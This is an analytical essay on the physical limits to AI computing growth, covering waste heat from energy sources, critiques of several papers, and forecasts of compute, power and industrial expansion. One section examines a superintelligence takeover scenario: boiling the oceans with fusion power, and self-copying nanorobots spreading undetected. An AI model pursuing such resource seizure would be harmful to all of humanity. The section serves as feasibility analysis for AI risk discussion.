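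Geothermal power is worse by this measure. At 12% efficiency, a plant brings up more than eight joules of heat for each joule of electricity. The 47 TW that naturally flows out of the Earth is already part of the Earth's heat balance, but the heat a plant extracts from hot rock would otherwise stay underground for a very long time.

Solar panels on bright desert sand add heat to the Earth because they absorb light that the sand would have reflected. The sand reflects around 35% of sunlight and a panel only about 10%, so the panel absorbs an extra 25% of the incoming sunlight. It turns about 19% into electricity, so it adds at most 1.3 joules of heat per joule of electricity. The real addition is a bit smaller, since clouds and air would have absorbed some of the reflected light. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats solar power as harmless because it redirects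 energy that was arriving anyway, which is right for panels on dark ground but not on bright sand.

The table shows how much warming would result if each source supplied 180 TW, about what solar farms on a tenth of the world's land could generate. It covers only heat, not greenhouse gases.

| Source of electricity | New heat per joule of electricity (J) | Warming from 180 TW (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0 | about 0 |
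| Solar panels on dark ground | about 0 | about 0 |
| Solar panels on bright desert | up to 1.3 | up to 0.4 |
| Gas, 50% efficient | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fission or fusion, 33% efficient | 3 | 0.8 |
| Geothermal, 12% efficient | 8.3 | 2.4 |

So a civilisation that ran on sunlight and wind could use considerably more power for the same warming than one that ran on fusion. Solar power on the ground still has a limit, though. The Earth reflects about 52,000 TW of sunlight, and panels dark enough to absorb all of it would add 102 watts per square metre, which would take the planet well past the runaway threshold. Extra energy brought down from orbit, such as power beamed from solar satellites, would heat the Earth just as burning fuel does, whereas computers in orbit would radiate their heat straight into space.

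### How other authors have drawn the line

Researchers worried about waste heat long before AI used much power. *limits to clean energy* (2008), a blog post, calculated that if everyone used as much power as Americans, the heat would come to about a third of a watt per square metre. Using today's population and a little over 9 kilowatts per American, the figure would be closer to 0.15. Either way, the heat would warm the planet by less than 0.3 °C.

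The post responded to Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Tufts and Harvard, who thought that growth would use up this margin. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* quotes his 2008 assumptions that world population would level off at 9 billion, that energy use per person in poor countries would catch up with that in rich ones by the middle of the 22nd century, and that non-renewable energy use would then grow by 1% a year everywhere. Chaisson concluded that waste heat would warm the Earth by 3 °C in about 320 years and by 10 °C in about 450, even with no carbon dioxide emissions.

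These figures look somewhat high but reasonable. People in rich countries used about 6 kilowatts each in 2008. On Chaisson's assumptions, the world would be using around 1,300 TW after 320 years, enough to warm the Earth by 2 °C if each extra watt per square metre adds 0.8 °C. The assumed growth is doubtful, because nothing in physics makes an economy use 1% more energy every year for centuries. If growth slowed, Chaisson's dates would be much later.

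Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, extend the argument to any Earth-like planet with a technological civilisation. They find that energy use growing by about 1% a year would make such a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, whether the energy came from the planet or from its star. Faster growth makes the dates much earlier. Energy Central also cites the physicist Thomas Murphy, who calculated that a tenfold increase every century would take humanity past all the sunlight falling on the Earth in 400 years, by which time the surface would be near the boiling point of water. (The post gives the growth rate as 2.9% a year, but that would mean a 17-fold increase per century. A tenfold increase takes about 2.3%.)

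Robert Freitas, who studies the design of molecular machines, estimated in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) that civilisation could safely release at most about 1,000 TW of heat, which he called a fairly liberal estimate. He noted that climatologists had speculated that 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps. At 0.8 °C of warming per watt per square metre, releasing 1,000 TW would add 1.6 °C to the warming from greenhouse gases, so many governments would probably find his limit too high.

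Freitas used the ceiling on waste heat to calculate how many microscopic robots the world could run at once. At a typical power density of 10 million watts per cubic metre, it could run 100 million cubic metres of robots, or about 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people. Together they would use 100 kilowatts per person, more than ten times what an American uses now.

He also doubted that engineers could raise the limit. Even removing the atmosphere, so that the surface radiated directly into space, would allow only about 20,000 TW of waste heat at today's temperature. He rejected sunshades in orbit because he thought they would devastate photosynthesis. That objection seems right for very large shades but too strong for small ones. A shade that blocked 1% of sunlight would offset about 1,200 TW of waste heat, which is more than his limit. Offsetting 20,000 TW would require blocking about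 a sixth of the light, which would seriously harm plants.

### The Kelvin Limit

The most dramatic recent estimate comes from Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. Robert Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Steven Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. If energy use grows exponentially at a rate *r*, the time until then is

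$$t = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left[\frac{P}{D_0}\left(\left(\frac{373}{T_0}\right)^4 - 1\right)\right]$$

where *P* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, *D*₀ is humanity's present energy use, and *T*₀ is the starting temperature. The logarithm comes to about 10. Growth of 1% a year would therefore reach the limit in 1,000 years, and growth of 15% a year in 67.

The logarithm equals 10 only if *T*₀ is 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates into space. But 373 K is a surface temperature, and the surface now averages 288 K, so comparing 373 K with 255 K leaves out the greenhouse effect. With 288 K in both places, the logarithm is 9.3 and the time falls from 67 years to 62.

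The choice of growth rate matters much more. Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15% annual growth to all the energy humanity uses, including petrol and heating oil, but 15% is the recent growth rate for data centres, which use 1.5% of the world's electricity. If only data centres grew at that rate, starting from 0.055 TW, they would still reach the Kelvin Limit in about 106 years. They would then be drawing about 440,000 TW, over twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so they would have to run on fusion or on energy from space.

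People would be in trouble long before the surface reached boiling point, as *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of 11 to 12 °C would expose most of the places where people now live to heat and humidity that nobody could survive without cooling. About 7,000 TW would be enough for that. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, it would reach 7,000 TW after 39 years, and the runaway threshold less than a decade later. (The post takes the starting figure to be the energy used to run data centres, and so expects the energy used to build them to bring the date forward. The figure in fact covers everything.)

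Nachtrieb and Smith add that efficiency can't get around the limit. This is true of power but not of computing, since more FLOP per joule means more computing for the same heat.

### Zhu and Zhu's countdown

Zhu and Zhu give a much shorter deadline in their second paper. They claim that the planet will cross a critical ecological threshold within 6.5 years, and that unrestrained AI could shorten this to four or five.

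Zhu and Zhu start from the Earth's energy imbalance. The Earth currently absorbs more sunlight than it sheds as heat, mainly because greenhouse gases have made it harder for heat to escape. They put the difference at 1.36 watts per square metre, or about 690 TW for the whole planet. Over a year that adds 2.19 × 10²² joules, most of which goes into the oceans.

Next they estimate how much more heat the planet can take. They assume that 0.3 °C of warming remains before the Earth reaches 1.5 °C above its pre-industrial temperature, and that each degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. Dividing the one by the other gives the countdown:

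$$\frac{0.3 \times 4.76 \times 10^{23}}{2.19 \times 10^{22}} \approx 6.5\ \text{years}$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the 690 TW is almost entirely heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases trap. Human activity produces 20 TW of heat, 3% of that total. Heat from data centres is less than 0.01% of it, and at the 2025 rate would take about 80,000 years to fill the same budget.

Zhu and Zhu describe the imbalance as "un-emitted waste heat", and their main equation sets it equal to humanity's waste heat, plus the heat from AI, minus whatever AI saves by making society more efficient. But the imbalance is about 35 times as large as that total. They also say, correctly, that carbon emissions are the primary driver of the imbalance and that AI's heat is still a minor factor, which undermines their equation.

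The error in the shorter deadline is large. To fill the budget in four or five years, AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW of heat. That is 10 to 20 times humanity's total power use and roughly 4,000 to 8,000 times what data centres use.

The heat budget itself has smaller problems. Zhu and Zhu attribute the 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree to the ocean's upper mixed layer, which is stirred by wind. That layer is usually less than 100 metres deep, but it would have to be about 320 metres deep to absorb that much heat. Their countdown also implies warming of 0.46 °C per decade, while the recent rate is about 0.27 °C. The world may still pass 1.5 °C within a few years, because it may already be closer to that level than they assume, but AI's waste heat would contribute almost nothing. The 1.5 °C limit is the more ambitious goal of the Paris climate agreement. The risk of lasting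 damage rises around that level, but Zhu and Zhu offer no calculation showing that the global ecosystem would collapse beyond it.

The Earth now radiates a bit less than 240 watts per square metre, and could radiate roughly a fifth more before it approached the runaway threshold. This contradicts the claim in their first paper that the Earth's outlet for heat is working near its maximum capacity, which would make even small additions dangerous. The actual problem is that the Earth has to get hotter to radiate more.

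Zhu and Zhu propose using AI to reduce society's waste heat, for instance by finding shorter routes for ships. That would save fuel, but even eliminating all of humanity's waste heat would reduce Earth's energy imbalance by only 3%. They also recommend using AI to help cut greenhouse-gas emissions, which could reduce the imbalance far more.

### Would a superintelligence boil the oceans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far more capable than people would probably destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. For example, according to a review in The Listener, the AI could boil the oceans dry by using them as coolant.

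Evaporating seawater carries heat away from a machine, but the vapour condenses higher up and releases the heat into the air, so the planet still has to radiate it to space. The oceans can store heat only for a while, and boiling them away would use up that storage capacity.

Boiling away the oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) gives their mass as 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms, and heating a kilogram of cold seawater to 100 °C and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 million joules. The true total would differ somewhat because the weight of all that steam would raise the boiling point. Boiling the oceans within a century would take more than 1.1 million TW, or over 55,000 times humanity's present power use.

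Ordinary fuels could not supply this much energy. By estimates that Nachtrieb and Smith collected, all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium would release about 6.4 × 10²³ joules, less than a five-thousandth of what is needed. Reactors that used uranium more fully would at most double or triple this total. Sunlight is also too weak, since the planet receives only 173,000 TW.

Fusion could supply enough energy to overheat the Earth. Seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, per cubic metre. Six deuterium nuclei that go through the full chain of fusion reactions release 43.2 million electronvolts, or 694 billion joules per mole (about 2 grams) of deuterium. All the deuterium in the oceans could therefore release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to boil them more than 4,000 times over. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, this fuel lasts until about 2200, but using it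 that fast on Earth would overheat the planet long before the fuel ran out.

Nobody has built a fusion power station. In 2022, a laser experiment in the United States got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser beams delivered to it, but far less than the lasers drew from the grid. Most planned reactors would burn deuterium with tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that they would have to make from lithium. Burning deuterium alone requires higher temperatures and is considerably harder. However, no known law of physics forbids a reactor that runs on deuterium alone, so an advanced AI might be able to build one.

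The machines that used the power could take up little space. Freitas expects useful microscopic robots to need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. At 10⁷, using 1.1 million TW would take about 110 cubic kilometres of them, enough to cover the Earth in a layer a fifth of a millimetre thick. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler calculated a higher density for molecular motors, over 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre. At that density a little over a thousand cubic metres would be enough, although Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes his caveat that a cubic metre of such motors presumably couldn't be cooled well enough to run steadily. The reactors, mines and factories behind these machines would be much larger, and to build them quickly the AI would need industry that could copy itself.

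Self-copying machines would also give off a lot of heat. Freitas studied a scenario in which microscopic robots turn all living matter into copies of themselves. Assuming that this takes about 100 million joules per kilogram, he found that robots slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months to finish. Faster robots would warm the planet more and be easier to detect. Waste heat therefore limits how quickly such machines could spread unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent them from spreading.

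The weakest point in the scenario is probably that the AI would also need a reason to use that much power on Earth. Some people who think such an AI is possible argue that it would do better to expand into space. The Sun emits enough energy to boil the oceans in ten seconds, and as much as all the oceans' deuterium could release in about 11 hours. Even with 1.1 million TW generated on Earth, lifting Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity to build a Dyson swarm would take about 50,000 years, so most of the power for the lifting would have to come from the swarm's first collectors.

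An AI that boiled the oceans would therefore gain only a faster start. Going from 2,000 TW to 1.1 million TW takes about nine doublings of industrial capacity. If industry could double as quickly in space as on the ground, the AI could move there once it reached 2,000 TW and lose little more than the time the move took. Guesses at this delay range from days to a few years. The delay might still matter to an AI that was racing a rival or had no patience at all, but it would be a small sacrifice for one that gave even slight weight to human survival or had agreed terms with its rivals.

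## How long could AI computing grow before it met these limits?

If AI computing grew fivefold a year, it would take about ten years to exhaust both the Earth's supply of sunlight and the efficiency gains still possible with present chip designs. If AI data centres kept adding power and chips kept improving at their 2025 pace, it would take nearly thirty years. Money, construction times and the supply of chips will probably slow growth well before then, unless robots can build new industry much faster than people do.

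### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's rough note of March 2025 is the most complete attempt to estimate the total room left for growth. AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips, and running the factories that make them. Forethought asked how far each of these could go if physics were the only limit, ignoring regulation and other human constraints.

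Forethought bases its software figure on human learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Forethought expects a future model, GPT-6, to need 10²⁹ FLOP of training. If that model were about as capable as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as much computing to learn, so better methods could save at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain isn't the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, and evolution had to build the brain out of living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

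This is the least certain part of the estimate. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report, the usual source for the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude, and the software figure depends on which value in that range is used. It also depends on the choice of model. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could already match a person, the first five orders of magnitude would shrink to three.

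Forethought puts the possible improvement in chips' energy efficiency at 200-fold (2.3 orders of magnitude) for present designs, based on a model by Ho and colleagues, and at 6.5 orders of magnitude for chips at the Landauer limit. The higher figure assumes 10 bit erasures per FLOP. With 344 erasures per FLOP, as in a textbook multiplier, the improvement would be about 5 orders of magnitude.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
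|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Chips, present design | 2 |
| Chips at the Landauer limit | 6.5 |
| Energy available on Earth | 5 |
| All of the Sun's energy | 9 more |

The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 from software and chips, and 23 from all three factors on Earth, or 32 using the Sun's entire energy output.

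### The energy figure, redone

Forethought assumed that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could raise its share 100-fold, to 10 to 30%. Solar power could then expand the electricity supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow AI's electricity use to grow 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounded down to 5.

AI's share of electricity use has grown since. AI-focused sites used about 175 of the world's 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 0.54%, so reaching 10 to 30% would now take a 19- to 56-fold increase. With these figures, Forethought's method gives 4.7 to 5.2 orders of magnitude of growth. The assumed 3,000-fold expansion of solar power affects the estimate more, because it would require covering much more of the planet with panels than people are likely to accept.

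| Ceiling on AI's power | TW | Orders of magnitude above 20 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30% of present electricity | 0.4 to 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| All the energy humanity now uses | 20 | 3.0 |
| 30% of solar power from a tenth of the land | 54 | 3.4 |
| 30% of the 11,000 TW implied by Forethought | 3,300 | 5.2 |

A ceiling of 54 TW seems much more plausible for computing on the ground than 3,300 TW. Combined with a 200-fold improvement in chips, it lets raw computing grow by 5.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 7.3 on Forethought's figures.

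### From room to years

The time until growth uses up a given amount of room is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{orders of magnitude}}{\log_{10}(\text{growth factor per year})}$$

Fivefold growth is slightly faster than the fourfold rate that Epoch AI found for the largest training runs. The slower rates in the table combine growth in electricity use with gains in chip efficiency. AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity in 2025, and chips get about 40% more efficient each year, which gives 2.1-fold growth. Data centres of all kinds used 17% more electricity, which gives 1.64-fold growth with the same efficiency gain.

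| Growth per year | Present chip design, 54 TW (5.7) | Present chip design, Forethought's energy (7.3) | Landauer limit, Forethought's energy (11.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 8 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| 4-fold | 9 years | 12 years | 19 years |
| 2.1-fold | 18 years | 23 years | 36 years |
| 1.64-fold | 27 years | 34 years | 54 years |

These times assume that chips and power reach their limits together, which is unlikely. If efficiency can improve 200-fold and rises by 40% a year, it would reach its limit after 16 years. Power growing by 50% a year would take 28 years to rise by five orders of magnitude, so only power would grow during the last 12 years. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* gives a slower improvement of 26% a year for a broader set of chips. At that rate, efficiency would reach its limit after 23 years.

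Fivefold annual growth in computing would reach the power limit sooner. With chips improving by 40% a year, power would have to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would use up five orders of magnitude of room for growth in nine years. By then chips would be about 21 times as efficient as now, far short of 200 times. Reaching the Landauer limit in 16 years would require efficiency to rise 2.5-fold every year, while at the present rate it would take 44 years.

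Data centres of all kinds used an average of 55 GW in 2025. Their power use would match humanity's current 20 TW after about 8.5 doublings. That would take 8.5 years if it doubled every year, or 38 years at the 17% growth of 2025. It would take 40 to 44 years at the rate implied by the IEA's projections for 2030, which is roughly one doubling in five years.

The blog post *reversible* claims that, by straightforward extrapolation, computing will use up all the sunlight that reaches the Earth "within decades". AI-focused sites would reach that point in 39 years if their power use kept growing by 50% a year, and all data centres would reach it in 95 years at 17%. Both figures assume that growth continues at the rate of one recent year, through conditions nothing like today's, so neither is a forecast.

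### Why growth would probably slow first

At the IEA's price of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, 20 TW of AI data centres would cost $800 trillion to $1,000 trillion. That is seven to nine years of world economic output, which is about $115 trillion a year. Better manufacturing could cut the price a great deal, but investors would still have to expect enormous returns from each round of building to pay for the next.

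Power stations also take time to build. According to Epoch AI, the most recent American ones larger than 3 GW took around five years. If every power source took that long and power use grew 3.6-fold a year, builders would always need to have about 580 times the existing capacity under construction. Solar farms and gas turbines are quicker to build, but with a two-year build time the figure would still be about 12 times. By comparison, world energy use has never doubled in less than about 18 years.

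Some of the recent growth also came from a source that can't last. In a written debate in 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues discussed how developers had scaled up by spending more on readily available chips. They thought that within a few years, further growth would require expanding the semiconductor industry, which takes longer than buying chips. The memory shortage of 2026 fits that prediction well.

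### What could stop training runs from growing by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether four constraints would stop the largest training runs from growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
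| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch based its power estimate on about 40 GW of American data-centre capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to a single training run, the run would have 8 GW.

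Total capacity has stayed close to that path so far. Growth of 15% a year implies 53 GW by 2026, and SemiAnalysis counts about 56 GW. But the projection for AI looks too low. If AI-focused sites use 525 TWh in 2030, as the IEA's latest figures suggest, they will draw an average of 60 GW worldwide. An American share of 45% would average 27 GW, and sites need more capacity than their average use. The largest site planned for 2030, Stargate New Mexico, would draw about 4.4 GW if it used as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. That is near the top of Epoch's range for one site.

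A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP may also need less than the 6 GW that Epoch AI first estimated. In later work, Epoch expects leading chips to improve faster than it had assumed, but thinks runs will lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year because developers want to try new methods without waiting. Using these rates in the original calculation gives 3 to 5 GW.

The supply of chips is harder to predict. Epoch's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The world had about 44 million in July 2026, including some at unfinished sites. If that stock grew 2.1-fold a year, it would reach about 590 million by the start of 2030, and one developer would need about a sixth of it to have 100 million. A long shortage of memory chips could easily prevent such growth.

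The range for data is so wide because a bigger model also needs more text, so the computing for a well-balanced training run grows roughly with the square of the amount of data. Fifty times as many tokens would support a run roughly 2,500 times as large. Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the usable data. AI can also generate training text, but its value at this scale is uncertain. *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a shortage would delay progress only until researchers invented methods that needed less data. People learn from far less data than language models do, so such methods must be possible, but this doesn't show how long they would take to find.

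Latency limits how much computation a training run can do in a given time. In each training step, data passes through the layers of the model one after another, then back again, and the next step can't begin until this one ends. Developers can process more data per step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data teaches the model less and less. Epoch calculated that delays in present GPU systems would cap a run at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP if it had to finish within nine months. If training runs grew fourfold each year from 2030, they would reach that cap between 2032 and 2035. That is earlier than any of the energy limits, but the cap applies only to a single run, so a company could still train several models or run millions of copies of one. Faster networks or different model designs could also raise the cap.

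Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### How fast could robots expand industry?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that an economy without human workers could double about once a year with today's production methods. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to economic growth. Binder thinks this is too low by an order of magnitude if AI can do every job.

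Binder used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He replaced all workers with computing, plus a $30,000 robot body for physical jobs. A robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. After that, growth depends on how fast machinery can produce more machinery. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then output *x*, a list with one entry per industry, has to satisfy

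$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here *A* is the materials used per unit of output, *D* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *K* is the equipment and buildings needed. The largest possible *g* is the economy's maximum growth rate. Suppose an economy has a single industry, where each dollar of yearly output takes 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 50 cents' worth of equipment. Then 40 cents is left for new equipment, so *g* is 0.4/0.5, or 80% a year.

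The real tables give the doubling times below, after allowances for construction delays and poorer ores.

| | Factories on an emergency schedule | Factories running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| All output goes into growth | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume part of it | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* presents the same main result of roughly annual doubling. But today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few mines and machine-tool factories to grow that fast, and Binder finds that the United States would need several years to change the mix. Growing the economy fourfold with present methods would also use up most of the world's oil. Growing it tenfold would push copper mining towards ores so poor that separating the metal takes 100 to 1,000 times more energy, although aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

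Readers of the article questioned whether chip factories could keep up. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so it could afford to overbuild them. One reader doubted that spending could make up for long lead times in such a complicated industry. Binder admitted that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. Current shortages suggest that the reader is right at least about the first few years.

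Another reader asked who would buy all these products. Factories can buy from one another for a long time, and countries in an arms race might want as much industry as possible. Binder argues in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that competition would make it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. That seems plausible for rival powers, but less so for voters who live next to the mines.

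Better technology could make industry grow faster still. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* sketches a solar power system of thin panels that need to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and energy production could double every few weeks even after counting the factories. But at around 100 TW, the panels would exhaust present reserves of iodine and caesium, and more complex products such as chips might limit the economy's growth long before that.

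*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Starting from one doubling a year, a thousandfold increase would take between 2 and 7.5 years. A commenter objects that this estimate understates how long a solar-powered factory needs to collect the energy to copy itself. The objection is strong for today's panels, which take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them.

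### A thousandfold increase in the 2030s?

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. At Binder's rates for present technology, those would take 7 to 22 years after full automation, plus the years spent changing the mix of industries.

Some people expect it sooner. In the 2023 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave 2031 as his median date for energy use to reach 1,000 times its present level. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 2177. Kokotajlo later explained that he expected uneven growth. He thought AI would match people around 2027, far surpass them within a year, and build a self-copying robot economy within about three more years. Growing 1,000-fold in those three years would take about ten doublings, or one every 3.6 months, which is two to seven times faster than Binder's rates.

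According to Cotra and colleagues, Erdil mostly questions how far to trust such arguments. He thinks compelling stories can be told both for and against a thousandfold increase within 20 years, and he doubts his ability to judge between them. He also thinks that plans of this kind leave too little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that building models and arguing over them is a better guide than rejecting a conclusion because it sounds wild.

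The physics supports Erdil here, at least for the Earth. A thousand times present energy use is 20,000 TW. Covering all the world's land with the best solar panels physics allows would supply about 18,000 TW. Getting the rest from fusion would add to a heat problem that is already severe at a tenth of that scale. So the forecast requires solar panels across the oceans or an industry in space, as well as very fast automation.

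Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect far less. *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) had a median answer of about 425,000 from 19 people. If the unit is terawatt-hours a year, as the size of the number suggests, the median is 2.4 times present use and the upper quartile is about nine times. The forecasters gave a 0.4% chance to anything above 100 million, a level still less than a thousand times present use. The sample is small, and the question covers only the first five years after AGI.

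### Do limits on computing limit what AI can do?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. His reasons include physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also notes that performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only steadily while computing power grew exponentially.

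If AI progress works that way, even an enormous amount of room allows a modest number of steps. Epoch AI notes that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would exceed GPT-4's by as much as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, a factor of about 10,000. Counting such leaps gives a rough sense of scale:

| Room for growth | Orders of magnitude | Leaps of 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Present chip design and Earth's energy | 7.3 | 1.8 |
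| Landauer limit and Earth's energy | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| The same, with Forethought's software gains | 23.5 | 5.9 |

One leap of this size took AI from writing barely coherent text to solving fairly difficult problems. Even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, six such leaps could take AI far beyond human ability before computing reached its physical limits.

Better software is the main reason given for thinking that AI progress could continue despite hardware limits. If Anyone Builds It cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall by 12 orders of magnitude in about 27 years, with no extra power. The rate could fall, because researchers made those gains while they had more computing each year for experiments. It could also rise if AI did much of the research. Thorstad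 and those who expect an intelligence explosion disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up progress in this way, which thermodynamics can't settle. Forethought itself accepts that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit.

### Is the brain near its own limit?

A human body runs on about 100 watts, which *If Anyone Builds It* takes as proof that nothing fundamental prevents general intelligence from using as little power as a large light bulb. The brain alone uses about 20 watts, or 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 would have used about 9,000 times as much energy running at its full 27 MW for 72 days. On the central estimate of the brain's computing, the cluster did about 40 times as many operations as a brain does in 30 years and would have used about 220 times as much energy per useful operation.

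Newer chips have closed much of the hardware gap. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about three times as many as NVIDIA's Rubin at 4-bit precision. Across Carlsmith's full range of estimates, the brain could be anywhere from 30 times less efficient than Rubin to 300 times more efficient.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in a 2022 essay on brain efficiency that a sudden leap past human ability is less likely if the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficiency. Machines that match the brain would then have little room left to become more efficient. If hardware could instead be a million times more efficient than the brain, machines that match it could soon become vastly more efficient.

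By the simplest measure, the brain's energy use is far above the Landauer limit. About 10¹⁴ signals cross its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) each second, and each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, 70 million times the limit at body temperature. Yudkowsky, counting differently, has put the ratio at about half a million.

Cannell thinks such comparisons leave out some of the energy that computing needs. He estimates that sending a signal along a wire takes at least around 10⁻²¹ joules per bit for every nanometre, and making the signal stand out from thermal noise also takes energy. Once he includes both, he finds that the brain is close to as efficient as ordinary, irreversible hardware could be.

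Cannell's critics answer that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy per nanometre. Optical fibre shows they are right about the physics. By Cannell's figure, sending a bit one kilometre would take a billionth of a joule, but commercial optical links use around a hundredth of that. However, light needs channels roughly a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which are too bulky to replace the brain's finest wiring. Cannell's estimate may therefore be a reasonable guide to dense conventional circuits, though reversible or superconducting ones could use less energy.

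Even if no machine could beat the brain's efficiency, engineers could use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A gigawatt would power 50 million 20-watt machines as efficient as the brain, and the 20 GW that AI-focused sites used in 2025 would power a billion. Signals in these machines could also travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, while those in the brain rarely exceed about 100 metres per second.
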